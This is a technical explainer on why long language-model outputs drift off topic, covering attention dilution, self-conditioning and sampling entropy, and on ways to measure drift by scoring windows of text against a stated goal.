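# Keeping a long generated text on topic: methods for holding a theme or goal during language-model decoding

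## How a language model writes, and what staying on topic means

A language model is a program that computes, for any stretch of text, how probable each possible next word is. Chatbots and writing assistants produce text by running a language model repeatedly, adding one word or part of a word each time. *LongWriter-Zero* (2025), a paper on training models to write at great length, noted that outputs could already exceed 10,000 words. It listed topic drift among their common faults, along with repetition, contradiction and collapsing structure.

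Drift occurs when a text leaves its set topic or goal and the task did not call for it. Suppose someone asks a model for a 10,000-word guide to lighthouse maintenance. The guide opens with the lamp, the lens and the paintwork. About 4,000 words in, a paragraph on fog signals mentions a ship that ran aground when the signal failed. The next paragraph names the ship, the one after introduces its captain, and the rest of the guide is shipwreck stories. Each sentence follows sensibly from the one before, so a reader who checks only the last page or two may notice nothing wrong.

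Methods for keeping a long text on topic range from pasting the request back into the text every few pages to changing numbers inside the model while it runs. Each acts on a particular step of generation.

### From prompt to continuation

Language models read and write tokens, which the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines as words or parts of words. In English, most tokens correspond roughly to words. Other languages often need more tokens per word. The textbook's German example, the title of a paper by Einstein, has 12 words and 27 tokens.

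The prompt is the text a user supplies. A chatbot usually also has a system prompt, a fixed text placed before the user's that sets the model's role and tone. The continuation is the tokens the model generates after these prompts. The prompts and the continuation together make up the context, which grows by one token at every step.

At each step the model takes in the whole context and gives every token in its vocabulary a score, the logit. A function known as softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. If uᵢ is the logit of token i, its probability is

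pᵢ = exp(uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ)

so that all the probabilities are positive and add up to one. Jurafsky and Martin work this through for the context "So long and thanks for", with a vocabulary of only four words. Logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" give probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

Decoding is the step that then picks one token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, which tends to give generic and repetitive text. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities. Plain sampling picks an odd token fairly often, because there are so many of them, even though each is very improbable. A common compromise is to divide all logits by a number, the temperature, before the softmax. At a temperature of 0.5, the probability of "all" in the example rises from 0.44 to 0.59, and at 0.1 it rises to 0.95. At 10, the four words are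 almost equally likely.

The new token joins the context and the cycle starts again. The model's predictions now depend on its own output as well as on the prompt. A sentence about a shipwreck makes further sentences about shipwrecks more probable, and the basic procedure has no step that compares the growing text with the request.

Lowering the temperature does not obviously help, because a text can drift this way without any improbable token. In an example from *Idea-Gated Transformers* (2025), a baseline model was given an opening about a bat that flew out of a cave. It continued for one word, then began to describe Batman and the men who created him. The paper used ambiguous openings designed to cause drift, so the example shows how drift can happen but not how common it is.

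### Inside the transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are neural networks with a stack of similar layers, from about 12 in small models to 96 or more in large ones. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025), an earlier draft of the same textbook, explains a few points about transformers that matter for drift.

For each token, the network starts with a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers that encodes the token and, in many designs, its position. Every layer computes something from this vector and adds the result back. The running vector is called the token's residual stream. In the early layers it mostly represents the token itself, and in the last layers it usually represents the predicted next token. After the last layer, one matrix multiplication converts the residual stream at the newest position into the logits. Because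 each layer adds its result to the stream, an experimenter can add a vector at any layer too, and the later layers will process it like any other contribution.

Most of the machinery in a layer works on each token separately. Attention is the exception: it is the only component that moves information from one token to another. Take the word "it" in "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired". To represent "it" well, the network has to draw on "chicken", and attention is how it does so. From each token's residual stream the network computes three further vectors, a query, a key and a value. The query qᵢ of the current token i meets the key kⱼ of each token j up to and including itself, and their match gives a score:

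score(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ / √dₖ

where dₖ is the length of the query and key vectors. A softmax over these scores gives attention weights αᵢⱼ that add up to one. The output is the weighted sum of the values, Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ, which (after one more matrix multiplication) joins the residual stream of token i. Each layer runs many such computations side by side, and each of these attention heads has its own matrices and so can look for a different kind of relation.

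A token can't draw on later tokens, so its keys and values stay the same as the text grows. Software can therefore store them in a KV cache instead of recomputing them at every step. The lighthouse request is still in the cache when the model writes the ten-thousandth word, as long as the text fits within the model's maximum context length, which is often tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens in current models. Text at this scale can therefore drift off topic while the prompt is still in the cache. The prompt shares a fixed total of attention with everything written since, and its share tends to shrink as the text grows, an effect known as dilution.

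### Topic, goal, form and persona

Someone who orders the lighthouse guide may want any of four things to stay constant:

- The topic is what the text is about, here the upkeep of lighthouses. A reader can judge it from the text alone.
- The goal is what the text should achieve, for instance that a new keeper can service the lamp, the lens and the fog signal without help. A reader can judge it only against the original request.
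- An instruction about form concerns the shape of the text: British spelling, numbered steps, a safety notice at the end.
- A persona is the character in which the model writes, such as a patient retired keeper.

A text can easily have one of these without another. A history of lighthouse repairs would stay on topic but miss the goal. The shipwreck stories could keep the spelling, the numbering and the old keeper's voice consistent to the last page, and writing in that voice might even make the model more likely to produce them.

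Many experiments on persistence test a language, a format or a persona, presumably because these are easier to check than whether page 30 is still useful to a new keeper. Their results may not apply to topics, partly because the text a model writes reinforces only some properties of its prompt. In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, Xiang (2026) let two small models write freely from pairs of prompts that differed in one respect: a single detail, the phrasing, the genre or the language. A simple classifier then used word counts from a short stretch of the output to predict which prompt had produced it. After 512 tokens, it could no longer distinguish details, phrasings or genres, but it still identified the language correctly in 81% of cases for one model and 84% for the other, where chance is 50%.

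According to Xiang, the prompt makes the first few words more likely to be French, and the model then continues in French because the text so far is French. Even so, one of the models switched language partway through 4 to 11 of every 32 texts.

Xiang did not vary the topic in this test, so it is hard to say where topic falls between language and genre. Lighthouse vocabulary plausibly leads to more lighthouse vocabulary, much as French leads to more French. But shipwreck vocabulary would do the same once established, so the mechanism that keeps a text on its subject could also keep it on the wrong one.

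Instructions about form also differ in how well they last. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (2026) found that, over many turns, agents kept following rules of the type "always include this" but became less reliable at following rules of the type "never do this". Output that obeys an "always" rule gives later turns a visible example to copy, which output that obeys a ban does not. The paper favours dilution as the main cause of the decay, though its design could not establish how much the copying contributes.

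*Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) reports nearly the reverse. When models had to follow a formatting rule while solving another task, compliance with bans on commas or certain words stayed at or near 100%. The rules that failed most were those that applied late in the response. For example, a DeepSeek model's compliance with an instruction to end on an exact phrase dropped by 50%. The paper's explanation is that a ban applies at every token, while a closing phrase matters only once, hundreds of tokens after the instruction.

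Both results may well be right, since one concerns long agent conversations and the other single replies. But they make it risky to predict how well a model will stay on topic from how well it follows a rule. "Write about lighthouse maintenance" resembles an "always" rule, but it also implicitly bans shipwreck stories. If the guide must finish with a chapter on fog signals, the model has a deferred instruction to follow as well.

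*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) defines persona drift as the progressive divergence of a model's behaviour from its assigned role. This drift seems to depend heavily on what the conversation is about. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) tracked the internal activations of three models and found that they moved only slightly away from the usual assistant character in coding and writing conversations, but much further in therapy-like conversations and philosophical ones about AI. *ContextEcho* (2026) studied 23 models in long coding sessions and did find substantial drift in some of them, mostly in how a model described itself and in its register. A model could change in those respects and still be working on the right program. For the lighthouse guide, a stable or changed voice is therefore only weak evidence of whether the text is still on topic.

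Similar caution applies to the newest work on steering, which means changing a model's activations to push its output towards some property. *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) found that a very brief push at the start often suffices, but tested this on safety, sentiment, politeness and two formats for the final answer to a mathematics problem, not on topic. A refusal is largely settled once the first word is "Sorry", while a guide can go off topic at any of several thousand later points.

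### Drift and legitimate development

A long text has to cover different parts of its topic. A lighthouse guide that is still describing the lamp on its last page has failed to do this, so change alone doesn't show that a text has gone off topic.

Whether a passage is on topic depends on the task. A chapter on the history of lenses belongs in the lighthouse guide, even if it shares few words with the chapter on paintwork and spends pages on glassmaking, because a keeper who knows why the lens has its shape is better placed to clean and align it. A romance between the keeper and a visiting painter does not belong, even if it takes place entirely in the lamp room and mentions the lens in every paragraph. Counting lighthouse words would get both cases wrong. A paragraph about a shipwreck caused by a neglected lamp may be the guide's best argument for regular inspection, but twenty pages of shipwrecks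 would be drift. If the request had been for a novel set in a lighthouse, the romance would be welcome and the maintenance schedule would be off topic.

Not all researchers define topic drift this way. *Projected Autoregression* (2026) measures it as the change in content between the beginning and end of a text, using Jaccard overlap, which is the number of words two passages share divided by the number of distinct words across both. On 50 prompts, every method tested scored above 0.88, where higher means more drift, in texts of a little over 100 tokens. Such high scores probably reflect the measure as much as the models, since two well-ordered paragraphs on one subject can easily share few words. A measure of this type would count the chapter on lenses as drift and give a better score to a text that kept repeating its opening paragraph.

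*Drift No More?* (2025) instead counts departures from the user's original preferences, instructions and constraints. This is closer to what matters for the guide, but it is also broader, because a lapse from British spelling would count. A drift score for topic and goal should therefore compare each passage with the request, or with what the request implies, and not only with the first page.

### Four places to intervene

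Further training can also reduce drift, as *LongWriter-Zero* attempts to do with reinforcement learning, but it takes place before generation begins. During generation, a method can intervene in four places, which differ in the access they require.

| Place | What one changes | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The text the model reads, for example by repeating the goal or supplying a plan | Text in and text out |
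| Output probabilities | The logits or probabilities, just before decoding picks a token | The logits at every step |
| Attention | The scores that determine how strongly later tokens draw on the prompt | The model's weights, and code that opens up the attention computation |
| Activations | The residual stream at chosen layers and tokens | The model's weights, and code that can write to a layer |

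A user of an ordinary chatbot can control only the context, but can still generate several versions of a passage, score them with a separate program and keep the best, without access to the logits. Changing the probabilities token by token requires a service that exposes them or a model on the user's own machine. In practice, only people who can run the weights themselves have access to attention and activations.

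Interventions on attention and on activations are easy to confuse because both change the network's internal computation. Xiang added a bonus to the attention scores between later tokens and the prompt, which gave the prompt more weight without changing its content. The behavioural test was whether a model kept following the instruction "answer only in French", which is again a matter of form. Activation steering adds new content through a vector that represents, for example, politeness or, in principle, lighthouse maintenance, whether or not the prompt mentions it.

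Deeper access to a model does not guarantee better control. Zhu and Zhu compared plain prompting with steering and found that prompting did well on sentiment, politeness and one of the two answer formats. Steering was stronger on safety and on the other format, which conflicted with the models' apparent tendency to put mathematical answers in a box.

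## Why the prompt loses influence as the text grows

If every new token spread its attention evenly over all the tokens before it, dilution would follow a simple formula. A prompt of P tokens would receive the share

P / (P + t)

once the continuation had reached t tokens. A 200-token request for the lighthouse guide would get 50% of the attention at t = 200, 9.1% at t = 2,000 and 1% at t = 20,000.

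How much this matters for a real text is less clear, because trained models do not spread their attention evenly and a small share of attention could still have a large effect.

### From attention to influence

A trained attention head can offset dilution for a while by giving a prompt token a much higher score than its neighbours. But transformers rescale each vector to a standard size before computing attention, which caps the scores when the weights are fixed. If every score lies between −B and B, no token can receive more than e^(2B) times the weight of another. Xiang shows that the prompt's share of attention then cannot exceed P·e^(2B)/(P + t). *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) also proved that softmax attention with bounded scores must spread out as the sequence grows.

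These results guarantee that dilution happens eventually, but they don't establish at what length. With B = 5, the formula allows a 200-token prompt to keep all of the attention until the text exceeds four million tokens. In practice the problem can appear sooner. *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?* (2026) attributes failures to find the right document at the million-token scale to the spreading of attention.

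Even a heavily diluted prompt could in principle keep its influence. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) pointed out that a layer can learn to ignore the content of irrelevant tokens, and that later rescaling can restore the strength of the signal from the relevant ones. This works best when the rest of the text is irrelevant. But the earlier chapters of a guide are highly relevant to its next sentence, so a model could hardly filter them out to strengthen the prompt's influence.

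Trained attention heads often put a lot of attention on "sinks", tokens that attract weight whatever they contain, such as the first token of the context. Xiang found that this made attention weights an unreliable guide to how much of the prompt's content reached later tokens.

### Attention and drift in conversations

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) made an early measurement of both drift and attention in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. They gave each of two copies of the chatbot LLaMA2-chat-70B its own system prompt, such as "Always reply in French", and had the copies talk to each other for eight rounds. To test a copy at a given round, they replaced the message it was about to answer with a standard question. A short program then scored the answer, for example by estimating the probability that it was in French.

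Compliance with the system prompt, averaged over 200 conversations, fell noticeably within eight rounds. GPT-3.5's compliance fell less, but still by about 10%. The system prompts covered languages, answer formats, characters, multiple-choice responses and facts to remember, so the decline shows drift from instructions rather than from a topic.

Li and colleagues also tracked the share of attention that one head of the smaller LLaMA2-7B gave to the system prompt. It dropped sharply from one turn to the next but stayed almost constant within each turn. If the prompt were simply being diluted, the share would decline smoothly regardless of who wrote the new tokens. Their explanation, derived for a simplified transformer, is that the model's own tokens stay in roughly the same region of its internal space as the prompt, while the other speaker's text introduces new directions.

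Even a guide written in one go, without interruptions, seems at risk of drifting from its prompt. The evidence for the plateau comes from a single head in 12 conversations, in a model that could read at most 4,096 tokens. Marwah, Garimella and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Fatigue in Autoregressive Transformers*, recorded attention in the last layer of nine models with 1 to 13 billion parameters and found that attention to the prompt decayed during generation. The decay began earlier when they padded the context with neutral filler. With 1,446 tokens of context, prompt attention was close to zero throughout the 60 steps they plotted, while with 192 tokens it stayed much higher.

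### How fast the prompt's trace fades

Xiang avoided the problem with attention weights by measuring the prompt's effect on the model's internal state. Xiang put the same human-written Wikipedia passage after two different prompts and compared the residual stream at each token. Because the passage was identical, any difference had to come from the prompt. If the model had written its own text from each prompt, the two texts would have differed, and a difference in activations could have come from either the prompt or the generated text.

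This difference shrank approximately as a power law, t^(−α). If α = 1, the difference falls to a tenth when the text becomes ten times as long. The table gives α for the first and last layers measured, averaged over four kinds of prompt pair: a one-word change, a paraphrase, a French translation and two unrelated sentences.

| Model | Untrained, first layer | Untrained, last layer | Trained, first layer | Trained, last layer |
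|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160m | 0.73 | 0.36 | 0.97 | 0.66 |
| Pythia-1b | 0.73 | 0.33 | 0.87 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | not measured | not measured | 0.95 | 0.55 |

In the deeper layers of trained models, α was mostly between 0.55 and 0.7, so 20% to 28% of the difference remained when the text grew tenfold. Training made the prompt's influence fade faster. In Pythia-160m, this change came very early in training, after roughly 0.3 to 1 billion tokens.

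The unrelated sentences come closest to a change of topic in this experiment. In the last measured layer of trained Pythia-160m, their difference decayed with α = 0.70, compared with 0.69 for a single changed word. The bigger change to the prompt had a larger effect at first, but the effect faded at nearly the same rate. A more distinctive request for the lighthouse guide might therefore have more effect at every point in the text but fade just as fast in relative terms.

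The prompt can influence a later token in two ways. On the direct path, the token attends to the prompt itself. On the relay path, it attends to an earlier token of the continuation whose residual stream has already absorbed information from the prompt. That earlier token is the same in both runs, so the relay carries information only inside the network. The first layer has no relay path because the continuation tokens have not yet absorbed anything from the prompt.

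In untrained Pythia-160m, relay made up 73% to 97% of the late difference beyond the first layer, and it barely faded in the deep layers. Training made this path lose more of what it carried. In the trained model, relay made up about half of the late difference in most layers, although the two paths partly cancel and Xiang considers only their sum reliable there.

Xiang also proved that the difference must eventually vanish. Let δₗ(i) be its size after layer l at the i-th token of the continuation. Then

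δₗ(i) ≤ K₁·δₗ₋₁(i) + (K₂/i)·Σⱼ≤ᵢ δₗ₋₁(j) + K₃·P/i

where K₁, K₂ and K₃ depend on the model's weights. The first term is the difference already present at this token, the middle term is relay, as an average over the continuation so far, and the last is the direct path.

Before the first layer the difference is zero, because both runs contain the same token. After the first layer, only K₃·P/i remains. In the second layer, relay averages terms proportional to P/j over all positions up to i. Since 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/i is roughly ln i, this contributes something proportional to P·ln(i)/i. Each further layer can add one more logarithmic factor. For a model with L layers, the result is

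δ_L(t) ≤ C·P·(L + ln t)^(L−1) / t

and for large enough t the division by t outweighs any fixed power of the logarithm.

For texts of realistic length, however, the bound is useless. The constant C can grow exponentially with depth and includes a factor e^Δ, where Δ is the gap between a token's highest and lowest attention scores. In layers 1 to 3 of trained Pythia-160m, the median gap was 17 to 18, which makes the factor larger than ten million. The bound constrains anything only when t is far above P·e^Δ, which means billions of tokens for a 200-token prompt. The measured exponents below 1 therefore neither confirm nor conflict with the theorem.

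The theorem also concerns one token at a time, for a given text. The proof does not rule out that many tiny influences add up over a long continuation.

The empirical part is more useful here, but its evidence is limited. Xiang, an independent researcher working alone, ran all the computations on one laptop. The measurements used only pretrained models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, and no passage was much longer than 2,000 tokens. In the trained Qwen models, the decay slowed towards the end of that range, so any extrapolation to 20,000 tokens is a guess. Boosting attention to the prompt to offset dilution did remove most of the decay, which is fairly good evidence that dilution causes it in these models. In a preliminary run, the model's own text gave decay exponents similar to those for human text, which fits poorly with the idea that only another speaker's words reduce the prompt's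 influence.

### The text takes over

If the prompt loses this much influence, something else must keep long texts from drifting off topic within a few pages. The best candidate is the text already written, which affects every later prediction whether or not the model still uses the prompt.

Xiang's free-generation test, in which the classifier could recognise only the language of the prompt after 512 tokens, fits this account. The generated text itself seems to have carried the language, since the models showed little sign of remembering it better than other features of the prompt. The internal difference between an English prompt and its French translation faded about as fast as the difference made by one changed word when the same continuation followed each prompt.

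This test is weaker evidence about topic. It used three scenes with 32 continuations per prompt, and the classifier used only word counts from the latest 8 or 32 tokens. One detail that varied in Xiang's prompts was whether it rained or snowed in Paris. A story could easily have moved from the weather to the metro by token 512 without this being a fault, and a classifier with so few words could miss a theme that a reader would recognise at once.

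Li and colleagues found that a chatbot can pick up an instruction from text written under it. Over several rounds of conversation, the chatbot under test began to follow its partner's system prompt, although it had seen only the messages its partner wrote under that prompt.

When a model writing a maintenance guide drifts off topic, the off-topic passage becomes evidence about what should come next. Suppose the request makes a maintenance guide 1,000 times as likely as a book of shipwreck stories, and each shipwreck sentence is twice as likely in the storybook as in the guide. Ten such sentences multiply the odds of the storybook by 1,024, which makes the two about equally likely. A language model does not do this exact calculation, but it has to do something similar to predict text well. In this example, the later text offsets the request even though the request still counts as much as it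 did at the start. If dilution also weakened the request, this would happen sooner.

One of Xiang's results may reflect this competition. In the deep layers of trained models, the prompt's influence faded more slowly when the shared continuation consisted of Wikipedia sentences in random order than when it was coherent text. In Pythia-1b, α was 0.09 to 0.18 lower with the shuffled sentences. Coherent text may give the model something relevant to attend to instead of the prompt, though Xiang did not test this.

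*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) describes a close parallel in long mechanical tasks called self-conditioning, in which a model's earlier mistakes in the context make further mistakes more likely. Asking the model to check itself did not fully fix this, but showing it only the most recent turns improved accuracy considerably because fewer old mistakes remained in the context.

That remedy suited a task in which each step needed little of the history. It would be risky for the lighthouse guide, where the latest pages may be the ones that have gone wrong. Unlike an arithmetic mistake, an off-topic passage can consist entirely of good sentences, so there is even less to prompt the model to correct it.

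### Randomness as a second source of drift

The first off-topic sentence needs a separate explanation. Sometimes it follows from a natural association, as when a passage about fog signals moves on to a shipwreck. Sampling can also produce one by chance, by picking a token to which the model assigned a low probability.

*Momentum Decoding* (Lan, Su and colleagues, 2022) states, citing earlier work, that the randomness of common sampling methods often leads to topic drift. Its own results for GPT-2-XL support this only weakly. On news articles, greedy decoding scored −0.47 for coherence, while nucleus sampling, which draws only from the most probable tokens, scored −2.61. But the score is the average log-probability that another language model gives to the text, so predictable text scores higher even when it is extremely repetitive, as the greedy output was.

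Better evidence comes from entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about the next token. *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models* (2019) showed that entropy rose as GPT-2 generated more text, whereas it would stay steady in a well-calibrated model.

In *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025) found the same in much larger base models, which are not trained to follow instructions. They sampled continuations of up to 1,024 tokens from four model families, with models of up to about 70 billion parameters. Entropy per token rose as the models continued Wikipedia articles and stories. When the models read human text instead, their average prediction error stayed level or fell slightly, so the added uncertainty seems to come from the models building on their own output.

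Cao and colleagues give a simplified explanation in which a model derails once it emits a token that it saw only once in training. With m training tokens, the chance of this at each step is proportional to m^(1/a − 1), where a describes how quickly frequency falls from common words to rare ones. For prose, a is close to 1, so the exponent is close to 0 and more data hardly helps. For code, a is about 1.5, so the chance is inversely proportional to the cube root of m. The measured pattern was similar. With an exponent of about −0.1, which is typical of prose, cutting the error to a tenth would take ten billion times as much data.

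A text can become vaguer while staying on its subject, so rising entropy is not the same as topic drift. But the mechanism fits well with the previous one. For example, an unlikely word introduces a ship's captain, who is then part of the context, so further sentences about him are quite probable. Lowering the temperature would make such unlikely words rarer, but it would not help the text return to its topic after one appears.

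Bizarre tokens probably matter less for chatbots. Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, lowers entropy, and that the largest tuned models now have too little of it. Such models should rarely produce a bizarre token.

### Evidence from larger, instruction-tuned models

The measurements closest to ordinary chatbots are mixed. In *Production and Perception in LLMs*, Marklová, Milička and colleagues (2026) measured how the prompt affects output probabilities in five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They asked the model to write a poem about animals and generated the first 100 tokens, then measured the probabilities it gave those same tokens when the prompt asked it to rate such a poem instead. In Llama-3.1-8B, their fitted curve for the gap between the two sets of probabilities fell by about half between the 10th and the 100th token.

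The gap also shrank with length in the other four models, three of which were instruction-tuned. In two of those three, Gemma-2-9b-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it stayed above the level produced by rewording the writing request. Instruction tuning may therefore help some models retain some of the prompt's influence, though 100 tokens is very short and both requests named the same animal. Marwah and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models deteriorated faster than base models below 3 billion parameters, but more slowly at 7 billion. For LLaMA2-7B, Li and colleagues found that training on human feedback raised attention to the system prompt but did not stop it from falling.

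*Did You Forget What I Asked?* provides some evidence that distance matters in large models. Adding one sentence telling the model to remember its formatting instructions raised compliance from 67–87% to 90–100%. The gain was largest, at 13 to 21 points, on the task where the instruction was farthest from the end of the response. Dilution would predict this, but a reminder also adds emphasis and might help even in a short text.

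*Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against simple forgetting. Seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, developed research proposals from briefs with fixed constraints. Each run had either one turn or six. In the six-turn runs, the user either wrote "Continue" or kept asking for something more novel or more elaborate. A judge model then scored from 0 to 4 how well the final proposal still answered the original research question, which is close to what this report calls the goal. The average was 3.99 after one turn, 3.96 after six turns with "Continue" and 3.64 after six turns with requests for more novelty or elaboration. The "Continue" runs used a different judge for one of the seven models.

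Under pressure, models also broke or stretched constraints they could still repeat correctly. The share of such runs ranged from 8% for GPT-5.4 to 93% for Llama-3.3-70B with one judge, and from 42% to 99% with a stricter judge. The amount of text a model produced did not predict whether it would break or stretch a constraint in this way.

The correct restatements are compatible with dilution, because the brief was still in the context and a model asked directly about the constraints is likely to retrieve them. It may still not be guided by the brief while writing about something else. Dilution is harder to reconcile with the findings that length made no difference and that six neutral turns had little effect. Kruthof deliberately kept the conversations short to separate drift from forgetting, so dilution could still matter at 20,000 tokens. But over a few turns, what the user asks for seems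 to matter much more than how far back the brief is. *Drift No More?* also found that drift in conversations levels off.

The idea that a text reinforces its own mistakes, called self-conditioning, has held up better in larger models, at least outside prose. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that earlier experiments on Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters found self-conditioning at every size. It disappeared when the models used their thinking mode, which has them reason at length before each answer. Those experiments tested table lookups and running sums, where a model can work out the right answer again at every step. In prose, a model that has written three pages about shipwrecks would have to reconsider the request itself, and might well treat the shipwrecks as part of the topic.

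## Deciding what must stay constant and measuring drift

The first step in measuring drift is to write down what the request requires, ideally before generation starts.

"About lighthouses" is too vague for this, since the shipwreck stories would arguably pass. A testable statement lets a reader who sees only one passage answer yes or no:

- Topic: the passage concerns keeping a lighthouse's equipment or buildings in working order, or explains something a keeper needs to know for that.
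- Goal: after reading the passage, a new keeper could carry out, check or better understand at least one task on the lamp, the lens or the fog signal.

If two people apply a statement to the same 20 passages and often disagree, the statement needs rewording. Checking the goal also requires a few questions about the whole text, such as whether it covers all three pieces of equipment, because every page of a guide could pass even if the guide never covered the fog signal.

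He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On Stable Long-Form Generation*, built tests of this kind into their prompts. They asked models for up to 500 sections and gave randomly chosen sections a theme, a keyword and a first letter. When 100 of 500 sections had these constraints, no model wrote more than 40 of them correctly. Every model failed to complete requests for more than 50 sections, and many stopped early, so much of the shortfall was probably due to missing sections rather than drift. A measure of drift should therefore count missing sections separately from off-theme ones.

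### Scoring the text in windows

A single score for a whole text can miss drift. In *Semantic Needles in Document Haystacks*, Aksoy, Sabrio and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to rate the similarity of paired Wikipedia passages from 0 to 100. The passages in each pair were identical except for one altered sentence. Every model's average score rose with passage length. When the middle sentence of a 19-sentence passage was negated, GPT-5.6 Sol consistently gave nearly perfect scores. GPT-4o and Gemma 4 gave scores up to 5 or 6 points higher when the altered sentence was in the second half of the passage, where drift is more likely.

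It is therefore better to cut the continuation into windows of equal length, score each one separately and look at how the score changes through the text. Good human texts also have digressions and low-scoring chapters, so scoring human-written texts on the same subject in the same way, with the same window length, shows how low scores normally go.

As an example with made-up numbers, suppose the lighthouse guide has ten windows of 1,000 words. Each window's score is the percentage of its paragraphs that satisfy the goal statement. Thirty human-written maintenance guides of similar length provide 300 control windows, 5% of which score below 55%.

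| Window | Content | Paragraphs that pass | Below the control's 5th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The lamp | 92% | no |
| 2 | The lens | 95% | no |
| 3 | How lens-making developed | 50% | yes |
| 4 | Paintwork | 90% | no |
| 5 | Fog signals, then a ship that ran aground | 60% | no |
| 6 | The ship and its captain | 17% | yes |
| 7 | Two more wrecks | 8% | yes |
| 8 | A rescue | 0% | yes |
| 9 | A wreck blamed on a neglected lamp | 40% | yes |
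| 10 | A famous wreck | 8% | yes |

A workable rule is to flag drift when two successive windows fall below the 5th percentile of the control. Window 3 falls below it, but its neighbors do not, so it is correctly left unflagged: the chapter on lenses belongs in the guide. Windows 6 and 7 both fall below it, so drift is flagged at window 7 and dated to window 6.

If the rule needed only one low window, it would flag about 40% of good ten-window guides, since 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40. Requiring two in a row lowers this to about 2% if the windows are independent. The real rate of false alarms will be higher because the windows aren't quite independent. For example, a legitimate chapter on glassmaking could fill two of them.

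The rule also misses some drift. The guide actually went off topic partway through window 5. If it had done so in window 10, no later window could have confirmed the drift. Shorter windows locate the change more precisely but give noisier scores. A text that goes slightly off topic and stays just above the threshold will pass however long it is.

If there are fewer than thirty human-written guides to lighthouse maintenance, manuals for similar equipment can make up the number, provided each is scored against its own purpose. The percentile's reliability depends on how closely these control texts resemble the generated one, so I-beam inspection reports would be a poor control for a chatty handbook.

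### Word overlap

The scorer that needs the least compute counts the words that a window shares with the request or with a list of topic words. It misses synonyms and gives high scores to repetitive text, such as a window that repeats "clean the lens" fifty times or keeps restating the request. The romance in the lamp room would also score well.

Overlap can mislead just as badly when it compares parts of the same text. *Projected Autoregression* defines drift as 1 minus the Jaccard overlap between the first and last thirds of an output. If those thirds are short paragraphs with 20 distinct content words each and they share three, the overlap is 3/37 and the drift score is 0.92, even if both are about the same lamp.

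Six of the paper's seven configurations had drift scores above 0.88. Plain greedy decoding scored 0.45, a misleadingly good result that came from text stuck in loops. Adding a repetition penalty removed the loops and raised the score to 0.97, the worst of all. The paper gives no scores for human paragraphs of the same length, which would have shown how much drift is normal.

### Embedding similarity

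An embedding model maps passages with similar meanings to vectors that point in similar directions. The usual score is the cosine of the angle between the window's vector and the topic statement's vector, which is 1 when they point the same way. Unlike word overlap, this score can reflect that "polish the optic" is about the lens.

What counts as a low similarity score depends on the embedding model. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured the average cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) between sentences of the same texts with three models, and found about 0.2 with the first, 0.6 with the second and 0.8 with the third. A rule that flags drift when similarity falls below 0.5 would hardly ever apply with the first model and almost always apply with the third. Setting the threshold at a percentile of the scores from a human-written control text avoids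 this problem, provided the same model scores both the control and the generated text.

Gao and colleagues also proved a result that helps explain why normal progress lowers similarity and repetition raises it. Suppose a passage has k sentences and its vector is the average of theirs, rescaled to length 1. Let C_pair be the average distance between two of its sentences, and C_mean the average distance between a sentence and the whole passage. Then

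C_mean = 1 − √(1 − ((k − 1)/k) · C_pair)

With ten sentences and C_pair = 0.4, the average distance between the passage and its sentences is 0.2. If all ten sentences are the same, the distance is 0. A window that covers a lamp's wick, fuel and ventilation is therefore some distance from each of them, while a window that restates the topic ten times stays very close to it. Real embedding models don't simply average sentences, but the two quantities had a rank correlation of 0.88 in a test on scientific papers.

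A second theorem shows that averaging over more sentences brings the vectors of different passages closer together, so very long windows look alike whether or not they are on topic.

The same difficulties affect similarity measured inside the model. He et al. asked Qwen2.5-7B for a text in 100 chapters. They averaged its residual-stream hidden states over 64 tokens and all layers, and compared later stretches with the one at token 100. The cosine similarity was 0.74 at 2,000 tokens, 0.30 at 5,000 and 0.34 at 10,000. It was 0.68 at 10,000 tokens with their method, which raises the logits of the next chapter heading once a chapter is long enough.

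He and colleagues interpret the fall to 0.34 as a loss of narrative context. But they grant that similarity naturally declines as the subject changes over 100 chapters, and there was no human-written novel for comparison. The unmodified model's output was also repetitive. In their analysis of word diversity, 69% of its three-word sequences were repeats. The low similarity could reflect new subject matter, degenerate text or a lost goal, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which. The rise to 0.68 probably reflects some real improvement, since the text became far less repetitive, but it doesn't measure how well the text stayed on topic.

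Other internal measures, such as the divergence of a model's predictions from those of a reference model, also need a baseline for normal change.

### Topic classifiers

A topic classifier is a model trained on labelled passages to estimate the probability that a new passage belongs to a topic. It can learn that glassmaking often appears in lens manuals, a connection that both previous scorers would miss.

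What a topic classifier learns depends on its negative examples. A classifier trained to separate lighthouse manuals from recipes and football reports will probably accept shipwreck stories too, because the words "lighthouse", "fog" and "keeper" were enough to classify every training example correctly. The negative examples should include close neighbours of the topic, such as shipwreck stories, tourist brochures and novels set in lighthouses. Even then, the classifier measures only what a passage is about. The request isn't part of its input, so its score doesn't show whether a new keeper would learn anything from the passage.

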